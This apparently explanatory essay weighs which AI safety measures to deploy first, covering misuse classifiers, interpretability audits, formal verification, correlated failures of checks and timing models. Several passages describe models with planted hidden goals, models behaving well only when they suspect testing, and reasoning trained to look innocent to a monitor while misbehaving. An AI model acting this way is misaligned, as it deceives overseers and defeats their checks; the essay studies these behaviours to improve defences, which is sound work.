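# Choosing which AI safety measures to deploy first when the most valuable ones are not ready

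## Why the best safety measure is often not the first available

An AI safety measure is any technique, tool or procedure meant to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Some measures work today. Others would prevent much more harm if they worked, but nobody can rely on them yet, and people are already using the AI systems that need them. Companies, governments and research funders therefore have to choose what to put in place first without knowing when the better measures will be ready or how dangerous AI systems will be by then.

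Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has worked on measures of both sorts. One is a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens prompts and answers and blocks dangerous content, in this case advice on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two stages. The first stage checks every conversation and needs very little compute, because it uses numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer. Suspicious conversations go on to a stronger classifier, which judges question and answer together. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this system and found no single trick that drew detailed answers to all eight of the forbidden questions, though expert attackers with automated tools did find such tricks for an intermediate version after a lot of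 effort. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to produce answers, and over a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

The other measure is an audit that could tell whether a model has hidden goals. A misuse classifier is little help with that because it guards against users with bad intentions, not against the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into English. One copy of the model writes an explanation of the numbers, another tries to rebuild the numbers from the explanation alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt numbers match the originals. To test the tool, researchers trained a small Claude model to have a secret motivation and gave it to an auditor who could not see the training data. The auditor found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with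 the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the audit still misses about six in seven hidden goals. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and the audit catches 15% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to about 8.6%. An audit that caught 95% of hidden goals would lower it to about 0.6%, but developers don't have one yet.

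### The measures and the vocabulary

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Many of the companies that build them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) collects a number of these policies. The second of four levels in the framework from G42, an Emirati company, calls for measures that include real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and access controls, and these three are ordinary engineering.

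Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. An interpretability audit examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it works on, for goals or behaviour that ordinary testing could miss. Ordinary tests can mislead because a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. When Anthropic applied its interpretability tool to a test of whether Claude would do destructive things while writing code, the tool's explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though its output never mentioned this. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. If those explanations are right, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it appears.

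Formal verification means proving mathematically, with the proof checked by computer, that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers would love to have such a proof for a frontier model, but Bengio and colleagues point out that existing proofs assume conditions in use match those in testing, and that the method does not yet scale to large models. It has better prospects on smaller targets, such as the code an AI system writes or the software that confines it.

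Developers combine evidence from all these sources in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two kinds of safety case that Google DeepMind's approach to misuse allows. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do the harm, or that its safeguards have withstood determined attack. With a reliable audit, a developer could also argue that the model has no goal that would lead it to do the harm.

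### Ranking by value and ranking by date

Someone planning a safety programme could rank these measures by value or by readiness. Value is the reduction in expected harm a measure would bring once in use, given what is already in place. Readiness is how close it is to reliable use on current frontier systems at a cost developers will accept. Both are hard to measure, but even rough estimates give two different rankings. A planner who worries most about models with hidden goals would put the reliable audit at the top for value and near the bottom for readiness, and the weapons classifier the other way round.

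The value list depends on the worry, though. A planner concerned with amateurs asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen would put the classifier at or near the top of both lists, which makes the choice easy. The value list also depends on how the company releases the model. If anyone can download the model and run it privately, the classifier is worth little because they can switch off an external filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on such models. Removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to later retraining in that subject as the usual methods applied after training did. That measure works deep inside the model and developers can use it now, so a valuable measure can be available early.

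The best safety measure often arrives late, however. Shallow measures come early because they reuse existing engineering. Monitoring and filtering tools resemble those used in cybersecurity and content moderation, as Casper and colleagues note, and nearly all frontier systems have them in some form. They are also easy to improve because everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, such as an attacker getting the recipe. Anthropic's engineers could count successful attacks, change the design and count again. Their first classifier added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor, about a year later, reached the 1% and 0.05% already mentioned.

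Interpretability researchers have no such simple measure, because nobody knows what a given set of activations really encodes, so nobody can directly mark an explanation right or wrong. This is why they test explanations indirectly, by rebuilding the activations from the text. The usual substitute is to plant a known quirk in a model, train the model to hide it, and see whether a tool helps an investigator find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models and had an AI investigator examine them. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the quirk in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model, by producing a large variety of text openings for the model to continue. Tools that did look inside helped on some models, but tools that helped with easy targets often made the investigator worse on hard ones.

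Even those numbers may be too high, because benchmarks built on narrowly trained quirks seem to make interpretability methods look better than they are, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also leaves open whether gains on planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arises on its own. Researchers therefore have to improve the methods and the benchmarks at the same time, which is slow.

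Formal verification is slow for a different reason. A classifier is useful if it stops most attacks, but a proof has to cover every case within its specification, including cases nobody thought of. Before the proof can begin, somebody has to write down exactly what the system must never do. This is feasible for "never write outside this folder", but nobody knows how to do it for "never deceive the user".

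The deep methods may not be the most valuable ones. Specialists disagree about how promising they are, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much practical value the close study of model internals adds beyond simpler techniques. A planner who waits for a measure is therefore also betting that it will be as good as its advocates hope.

### Three things that "waiting" can mean

When somebody proposes to wait for a better safety measure, it helps to ask what exactly would stop in the meantime.

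The first safety measure available may be weaker than one that isn't ready yet. Suppose a company has a working classifier but leaves it switched off until a more valuable audit is ready. Hardly anyone would defend this if it were put so plainly, since users could get weapons advice in the meantime and the audit would arrive no sooner. An argument for withholding a working measure needs a further claim, such as that the measure will make managers complacent or that the company will find it hard to replace later.

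More often, the proposal is to shift spending from deploying today's methods to researching the better one. This is a respectable position, but the developers' own researchers have argued against it in print. Shah and colleagues wrote that some approaches offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are "ready sooner, but with rough edges". Because they thought it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, they wanted an "anytime" approach that the company could put into effect quickly whenever it became necessary, and they concentrated on measures that fit the existing way of training models.

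Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching models whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, argues that a full understanding of the problem could take many years. Developers should therefore build half a dozen imperfect and largely independent checks, and retrain the model whenever one of them gives a warning. Six independent checks that each catch a bad model half the time would all miss it in fewer than 2% of cases, but if each caught it only 15% of the time, all six would miss it in 38% of cases. Independence is also hard to achieve. The essay concedes that repeated retraining against the same checks tends to select for models that slip past them, and that the plan largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. Its checks include interpretability audits, so it recommends using that unready measure now, as one check among several, while improving it.

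Another measure is to hold back the AI system itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it. The announcement says the delay is mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the alignment of its goals (reproduced on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei says six weeks matters commercially because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

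People who argue about "waiting" often have different items from this list in mind, and an argument that works against one can fail against another. The most common objection is that harm will happen in the meantime. This is a nearly decisive argument against switching off a working classifier. It is a weaker argument against funding research, because moving a million dollars out of research does not necessarily buy any extra protection this year. It is partly an argument for holding back the AI system, because a model that does not exist cannot hurt anyone, though competitors' models still can.

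*Putting up Bumpers* says that developers cannot count on being able to wait. This remark is about holding back AI systems, but a reader could easily take it as a reason to cut long-term research, which would need a separate argument. The essay also acknowledges that making a model safe may turn out to be enormously slow and expensive, in which case its plan works only if competition and regulation let developers take the time they need. Developers would then need both early measures to find the problem and a slower pace to give people time to fix it.

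### When there is a real choice

If a company can run the classifier and also pay for the research, it should do both. It has to choose between them when they compete for something scarce, such as money, staff, attention or political will, or when one makes the other less effective.

How much safety measures compete for money depends on what they cost. A classifier that adds almost a quarter to computing costs competes seriously with everything else in the safety budget, while one that adds 1% barely does. The audit tool is now the more expensive of the two, because training it takes reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it translates. Staff can be scarcer than money, but their number is not fixed. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant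 number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety work. A company that can do that can expand its audit team without shrinking its classifier team.

Attention and political will are harder to replenish. A legislature that has just passed a law on outside testing may not return to the subject for years, whatever researchers discover in the meantime. Elsewhere, deployment and research compete less than they appear to, because they need different things. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For child sexual abuse material in particular, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the obstacles lie in standards, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. Cutting the interpretability budget would do little for adoption, which depends on companies' incentives and on someone holding them to account.

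One measure can also damage another directly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that text for signs of bad intent. This kind of monitoring is available now and takes few resources. But if developers train the model to produce reasoning that passes the monitor, the model can learn to write innocent-looking text while still misbehaving, a danger that Bengio and colleagues describe. The monitor is then unreliable, and the developers have also lost evidence that a later, better audit could have used. Since the damage comes from training on the monitor's verdicts rather than from running it, the sensible response is to keep the monitor and restrict that use.

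Work on one measure can also help another. The first stage of Anthropic's weapons classifier needs little compute because it reads numbers Claude has already computed. That stage grew out of the company's interpretability research, so work towards an audit that nobody can yet trust made the classifier cheaper to run. The two measures hardly conflict at Anthropic, but a smaller developer with five safety engineers and a release date might have to pick one.

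## What makes a safety measure valuable and what makes it ready

A developer who can add only one safety measure needs to know how much each candidate would add to the measures already in place. That can differ a lot from how good each candidate is on its own. To find the expected harm from an AI system, multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. The value of a measure M is the fall in that total when M joins the existing measures:

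value of M = (expected harm without M) − (expected harm with M)

A measure's value depends on the threat it covers, its chance of success, how long it keeps working as models improve, and whether it fails in the same cases as the other measures.

The size of a threat limits how much harm a measure against it can prevent. If hackers using a chatbot account for 5% of the expected harm, even a perfect defence against them can remove no more than 5%. Rival products can lower this limit because, as Shah and colleagues point out, attackers can switch to a less protected model if only one developer protects its own. Some research on priorities covers only the threat. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but leaves the effectiveness of countermeasures to future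 work.

The chance of success combines doubt about whether a measure works at all with doubt about how often it works. For example, one check might be known to catch 40% of dangerous models, while another has a 50% chance of catching 80% and a 50% chance of catching none. Both catch 40% on average, so the formula gives them the same value, but the second is riskier because, if it doesn't work, it will miss every dangerous model the company ever builds.

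A safety measure's value depends partly on how long it works, because models keep changing. Suppose one check prevents eight units of harm a year until new models defeat it after six months, while another prevents three units a year for three years. The first prevents four units and the second nine. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, may be short-lived. It steers a model towards the answers people rate highly, so it stops working once people can no longer tell which answers are good. Checks that use AI models to monitor other AI models might last longer, since the monitors improve too.

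### Whether checks fail together

Suppose a developer has a check that misses 20% of dangerous models and can add a second with the same miss rate. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 20% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 4%. If they fail on the same models, together they still miss 20%. For cases in between, the joint miss rate is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their failures, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

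A weak check can therefore be a better addition than a strong one. Suppose a developer's existing check misses 20% of dangerous models. Adding a strong check that misses only 18%, all of which the existing check also misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 18%. Adding a weak check that misses 60% but fails independently lowers it to 12%. A developer with no checks should still start with the strong one, which catches 82% of dangerous models by itself.

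The more safety measures a developer combines, the more their protection depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincided perfectly.

Software engineers have met this problem before. Some hoped to make critical software reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were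 told not to discuss it with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. They think voting may still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently.

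AI models' errors may be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two AI monitors each missed 20% of cases and their failures were that closely correlated, together they would miss about 16%.

Forecasting differs from monitoring, and those models are no longer current. Newer models may well be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. If this holds for monitors, a second monitor can lose value over the years even if its own performance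 doesn't decline.

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven ways of making models safe, most of them training methods. They asked which methods might fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The three cheapest techniques share five of these weaknesses, largely because all three rely on the standard way of training models. Debate and representation engineering, which are moderately expensive, complement each other better. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Apart from cost, both fail under only one of the conditions, which is that models carry over the lessons of safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

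This comparison is based on argument rather than experiment, and some of its entries are questionable. For a method called iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, the summary table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses, but according to the text, the models may be prone to both. The table also gives a likely weakness and a far-fetched one the same weight. But the comparison at least addresses the right question, which a list of each technique's separate merits would not.

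### The parts of readiness

Readiness has five parts. Technical maturity is how far a measure has come from an idea towards a working tool. Overhead includes compute, staff time and any loss of performance. Fit is how little developers would have to change how they train and run their models. The other two parts are evidence that the measure works and developers' willingness to adopt it. A measure that fails badly on any one of the five will not be in reliable use, even if it does well on the others.

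Dung and Mai give the extreme example of everybody going back to AI systems like those of 2010, which could not cause a catastrophe. The technology is mature and the evidence is excellent, but hardly any company would agree. They call the money or performance that developers must give up for safety a "safety tax". Other proposals have different problems. Mathematical results support debate under idealised assumptions, but Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration in a highly capable general model. Iterated amplification needs too much human labour.

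Willingness to build a safety measure can change without any technical progress. Scientist AI, for example, is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company in a close race is unlikely to build it. They suggest that a publicly funded project could build it without worrying about falling behind competitors.

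Engineers in other fields often describe maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed for space hardware. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual missions. The scale works reasonably well for safety measures that are outside the model, such as controls on who can copy its weights.

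It works less well for measures that depend on a particular model. The first stage of Anthropic's weapons classifier reads numbers from inside Claude, and those numbers can mean something else in a new version. Engineers then have to retrain and retest that stage, so a model upgrade can drop a measure from level 9 to level 5 or 6. Spacecraft engineers have a similar problem when they reuse an old part in a new design, but AI companies release new models several times a year. AI companies also face attackers who search for a classifier's weak points, unlike the radiation that spacecraft parts must withstand.

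A developer could still use the scale by rating each measure separately for each model, for example "level 9 on the current model, level 5 on the next". The levels would leave out cost and willingness to adopt the measure.

### The "anytime" criterion

Google DeepMind's "anytime" criterion tests readiness differently: a measure passes if the developer could put it in place at short notice, even if it isn't running yet. Shah and colleagues accept weaker guarantees to get measures that fit how developers build models now, but they still recommend some investment in slower research, including formal methods and the science of deep learning.

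This choice depends on two predictions. The first is that developers will keep building AI much as they do now, by training large models with more and more computing power and data. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their plan if another approach took over. The second is that capabilities will not leap far ahead in a single step, so developers can test their measures on slightly weaker models first. The steps may still come very quickly.

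This criterion conflicts somewhat with independence. Measures that fit easily into today's training tend to share its weaknesses, as do the three techniques of Dung and Mai's that need few extra resources. A developer who chose measures only for their fit could end up with many that all fail together. Google DeepMind's plan partly avoids this with a second line of defence, which treats the model as an untrusted insider and restricts and monitors what it does. Those restrictions can hold even if the training has failed. Dung and Mai left monitoring and similar controls out of their comparison, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in it.

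### How specialists rank the options

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research on two questions. Importance was how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, mostly rating only the areas they knew. This left 76 areas with enough answers to rank, including these:

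| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
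| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI models | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| 76 | Mathematical study of how training finds its solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The raters scored testing and monitoring highly and the theory of deep learning poorly. They rated access control, which protects a model's weights from theft, among the most important areas, but doubted that $10 million would make much progress on it.

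The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and it would have come third if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5. Agent monitoring's fourth place is more reliable, since nine people rated it and they disagreed little. Many participants were probably also rating their own field, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether this raised the scores.

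Tractability is also different from readiness. Developers already train models on feedback from other models, yet this ranked 69th, perhaps because the raters saw little left to gain from more research. The raters also judged each area separately, so their scores don't indicate whether two highly rated measures would fail together.

A workshop on AI security took a similar approach a year later. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had 14 experts rate the importance of possible projects and seven others rate the effort each would take. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

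average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing projects + 1))

Projects to develop ways of auditing AI companies scored 36.83 for importance and 1.74 for cost-effectiveness. Projects to prove that an AI system cannot take certain dangerous actions scored 35.20 and 0.03. The experts thought them about equally important, so nearly all of the gap in cost-effectiveness comes from the effort involved and the number of projects already under way. The most cost-effective project, a public collection of security guidance, scored only 8.75 for importance. By the published scores, auditing was the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by Irregular, the security company that worked on the study with the research institute RAND, says many of the most important projects are also among the hardest.

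These numbers need even more caution than the earlier ones. The organisers counted a rating of 5 as 100 points and a rating of 4 as only 10, so a few top ratings could raise a project's score a lot. One existing project halves the cost-effectiveness score, regardless of how good that existing project is. Irregular, whose staff helped to design the method, sells audits and attack tests, and projects on those two subjects came second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

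Even so, both surveys support the broad conclusion that provable methods rank lower when the ranking accounts for difficulty, while ways of testing AI systems stay near the top.

### A measure that nobody can check

Suppose researchers invent a training method meant to remove hidden goals from a model. It would be very valuable if it worked, but a model with no hidden goals may behave exactly like one with well-hidden goals, so nobody can tell whether the method has done anything.

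A method that probably doesn't work can still have value under the definition. Suppose 10% of new models have hidden goals, and the method has a 30% chance of working perfectly and otherwise does nothing. Using it lowers the expected share of models with hidden goals from 10% to 7%. If the developer also has an independent check that catches half of such models, the method lowers the risk of releasing one from 5% to 3.5%. But if the developer trusts the method enough to drop the check, the risk rises from 5% to 7%.

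Being impossible to check is a bigger problem for an audit than for training. Training can protect people even if no one knows that it worked, but an audit protects them only if somebody acts on its result. A manager has little reason to delay a release because of an audit that nobody can check.

Testing the audit on more examples would help, but few are available. To be 95% confident that an audit misses fewer than 5% of hidden goals, researchers would have to see it succeed on 59 affected models in a row. AuditBench, the set of models with planted quirks, has 56, so even a perfect score would fall just short. Butler and Finelli described a similar limit at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that experiments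 cannot show, at those rates, that separately written versions fail independently.

Developers can sometimes test whether safeguards would stop a hostile model without knowing whether the real model has hidden goals. Testers train or instruct a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real harm, then see whether the safeguards stop it. Shah and colleagues call this a control evaluation. A hostile model might still try something the testers did not think of, but they can count the failures they see and fix them.

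The unverifiable training method thus has some value but is far from ready, because it lacks evidence. A developer can reasonably use it if it takes few resources and does no harm, but should not rely on it in a safety case. Finding a way to check such a measure may be more useful than trying to improve it. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues seem to have taken this view of interpretability. They ranked validating and applying interpretability methods 13th, with little disagreement. They ranked feature and circuit analysis 60th, and disagreed about it more than about almost any other area.

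## When to deploy a weaker measure and when to wait: the timing models

When a developer has a weak safety measure that works now and hopes for a strong one in a few years, whether to wait depends on how long deploying the weak one would delay the strong one. A small model gives the longest delay worth accepting.

### The break-even delay

Suppose the weak measure cuts yearly risk by a fraction a from today. The strong measure would cut it by a larger fraction b, but only after T years, when it replaces the weak one. If the yearly risk r stays the same, the weak measure prevents a × r of harm in each of those T years, or aTr in total. If it also delays the strong measure by d years, the developer spends those years with a cut of a instead of b, and loses (b − a) × r × d. Deploying the weak measure first pays as long as the delay is shorter than

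d* = aT ÷ (b − a)

In this example, the risk is 2% a year for five years. The weak measure cuts it by 20% starting now, and the strong one cuts it by 70% starting in three years, so a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and T = 3. The break-even delay is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 years. The table shows the five-year risk for this case, in the "steady" column, and for two others in which the same total risk falls at different times.

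| Strategy | Steady risk (2% every year) | Rising risk (1, 1, 1, 3, 4%) | Falling risk (4, 3, 1, 1, 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak measure only | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Strong measure only, after three years | 7.2% | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| Weak, then strong with no delay | 6% | 4.5% | 7% |
| Weak, then strong a year late | 7% | 6% | 7.5% |

(Adding yearly risks slightly overstates the chance of a disaster that can happen only once. A risk of 2% a year for five years comes to 9.6%, not 10%.)

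With steady risk, the size of the risk doesn't affect the choice, so two planners who disagree tenfold about how dangerous AI is should still choose the same measure if they agree about a, b and T. The timing of the risk does matter. In the rising case, deploying the weak measure does more harm than good if it delays the strong one by a year, because the developer then lacks the strong measure during a year with a 3% risk. The break-even delay falls from 1.2 years to 0.4. In the falling case, deploying the weak measure is better than waiting for the strong one, even if the strong one then never arrives, because most of the danger has passed by the time the strong one would be ready. Risk might fall like this if a new model can break into old software and defenders then spend a few years repairing it.

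A more general version of the rule covers all three columns. Deploying the weak measure first is better if the total risk during the delay is less than a ÷ (b − a) times the total risk during the wait for the strong measure. With these numbers, a ÷ (b − a) is 40%.

The same model can show how many people to move from the strong measure to the weak one. Suppose ten researchers would finish the strong measure in three years, and some of them must run the weak one until then. If half the staff would take twice as long, the break-even share of staff to move is a ÷ b, or 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 29%. Under steady risk, moving two of the ten is worth the nine-month delay to the strong measure, but moving four is not worth the two-year delay. Under the rising risk, the break-even share is only 12%, so moving even two people would be a mistake.

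A developer who doubts that the strong measure will work has more reason to deploy the weak one. Suppose the strong measure has an even chance of never working, and a developer who waited for it would then fall back on the weak one. If risk is steady, deploying the weak measure now still prevents 1.2 percentage points of risk in the first three years, but each year of delay to the strong measure adds only half a point on average instead of a full point. The break-even delay doubles to 2.4 years, which is longer than the two years that remain, so the developer should deploy the weak measure whatever delay it causes.

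The inputs are guesses, and d is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe when the strong measure would otherwise have arrived. A rough guess is sometimes enough. For example, Anthropic's weapons classifier probably delays a reliable audit very little because it shares research with the company's audit work, and a delay of a few weeks would not change the decision in any column of the table.

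### Why firms put off buying new technology

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades. A factory owner can buy a machine today or wait for a better one, and waiting can be the right choice even when today's machine would pay for itself.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and will save a factory $120, for a profit of $20. There is an even chance that next year somebody will sell a better machine at the same price that saves $180, for a profit of $80. The factory has room for only one machine and cannot resell it. If the owner waits, the average profit is $50, less perhaps $12 in savings lost during the year, which leaves $38. Waiting therefore beats buying now by $18. This gain comes from keeping the choice open until more is known, and economists call it option value.

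The result depends on the owner being unable to undo the purchase. If the seller would take the old machine back for a full refund, the owner could buy today, collect the $12 and still switch next year if the better machine appeared. Buying today would then be worth $50 and waiting only $38.

Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that a manager who expects a breakthrough may hold off on adopting the current technology, because a firm usually cannot recover money it has sunk into a technology too early (recounted in Roche, 2007, *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress*). Later economists turned this argument into mathematical models, and *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys many of them. In Balcer and Lippman's 1984 model, a firm knows exactly what the current technology is worth but not when a better version will come. The announcement of a new discovery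 alone can make the firm delay buying the current version.

Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) treated both the date and the size of future improvements as uncertain. In their model, technology never gets worse, and the firm adopts as soon as the best available technology passes a threshold. If the firm can adopt only once, this threshold is higher than under the ordinary investment rule of buying once expected gains exceed the cost, so the firm should wait longer. According to Hoppe, Doraszelski later showed that the threshold is also higher when the firm can switch a limited number of times.

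In Roche's own model, firms wait longer when progress is faster or more erratic. The model also has the odd result that a firm should never buy the best technology yet invented on the day it comes out, because when research has just set a record, another may soon follow. The firm should buy it once the latest products have fallen well short of it, because a better one is then unlikely to appear soon.

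Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. Weiss studied printed circuit board makers deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. Hoppe reports that uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting the current version. Inventors had developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, by 1949, but no large American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of the country's steelmaking capacity. Doraszelski argues that steelmakers may have been waiting for the furnace to improve, though the delay could also mean that managers were just slow.

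Firms may also wait to find out whether a technology works at all. In Jensen's 1982 model, the firm watches a series of good and bad signs, updates its estimate after each one, and adopts once it is confident enough. Watching is free in that model, so the firm eventually adopts any profitable technology. McCardle showed that if every observation costs money, the firm may permanently give up on a profitable technology. An AI company testing an interpretability audit is closer to McCardle's firm, since every test takes staff and compute.

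### Where AI safety differs

The economic models favour waiting because a firm that delays buying a factory loses some profit but can still buy it later. An AI developer who waits for a better safety measure risks a disaster that no later measure can reverse, so waiting, like deploying, can be irreversible.

Suppose today's machine in the factory example also prevents a 5% yearly chance of a fire that would destroy a $1,000 factory. Waiting a year now costs another $50 in expected losses, which exceeds the $18 advantage of waiting. The owner should therefore buy today, even though the better machine may still arrive next year.

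Many safety measures are also much easier to undo than a steel furnace. Anthropic replaced its first weapons classifier with a cheaper one about a year later. When a measure is mostly software and the company can switch it off, deploying it is close to buying a machine with a full refund, and the company gains little by waiting. The economic argument for waiting applies better to a law that prescribes a particular test, or a data centre built around one security design.

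These models usually assume that technology improves regardless of what the firm does. In Roche's model, for instance, new technology appears at the same rate whether or not the firm buys any. A steelmaker can reasonably assume that somebody else will improve the furnace. But safety measures often improve because people use them and see how they fail, so a developer who waits for a better version may be delaying it. If all the leading developers wait, there may be nobody left to improve the measures.

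Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which this kind of waiting may mean that nobody ever adopts a technology, even a good one. The first firm to adopt it reveals its true quality to the others, so each firm would prefer that another go first. AI companies could wait for each other in the same way when a measure is expensive to try, such as stopping a release because of an audit. Publishing the results of such trials helps everyone else, but it also strengthens the incentive to let another company pay for them.

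A firm that buys too late loses its own money, but if an AI company deploys a safety measure too late, many of the people harmed will have had no say in the decision. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore wait too long, even if its calculations are correct.

### When to do the research

So far the date of the strong measure has depended only on delays, but it also depends on when people do the research. The philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one main reason to do the work later and four to do it sooner.

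The reason for delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly than close ones, so early work is more likely to address the wrong problem or pursue the wrong solution. Somebody might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that developers build another kind, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

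Course setting, which means working out what to aim for, is more valuable early because a field heading the wrong way wastes less effort if it turns sooner. Self-improvement, such as training or making an organisation run better, also brings benefits for longer if done early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord estimated that money invested in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an hour spent early recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work.

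The fourth reason is serial depth, meaning that some projects consist of steps people have to finish in order, as builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding workers at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this reason, because business examples suggested a lead of a couple of years at most. Serial depth also complicates the staffing rule above. If an audit depends on a long chain of discoveries, taking two people off a team of ten may delay it by much less than nine months, but starting a year late delays it by about a year.

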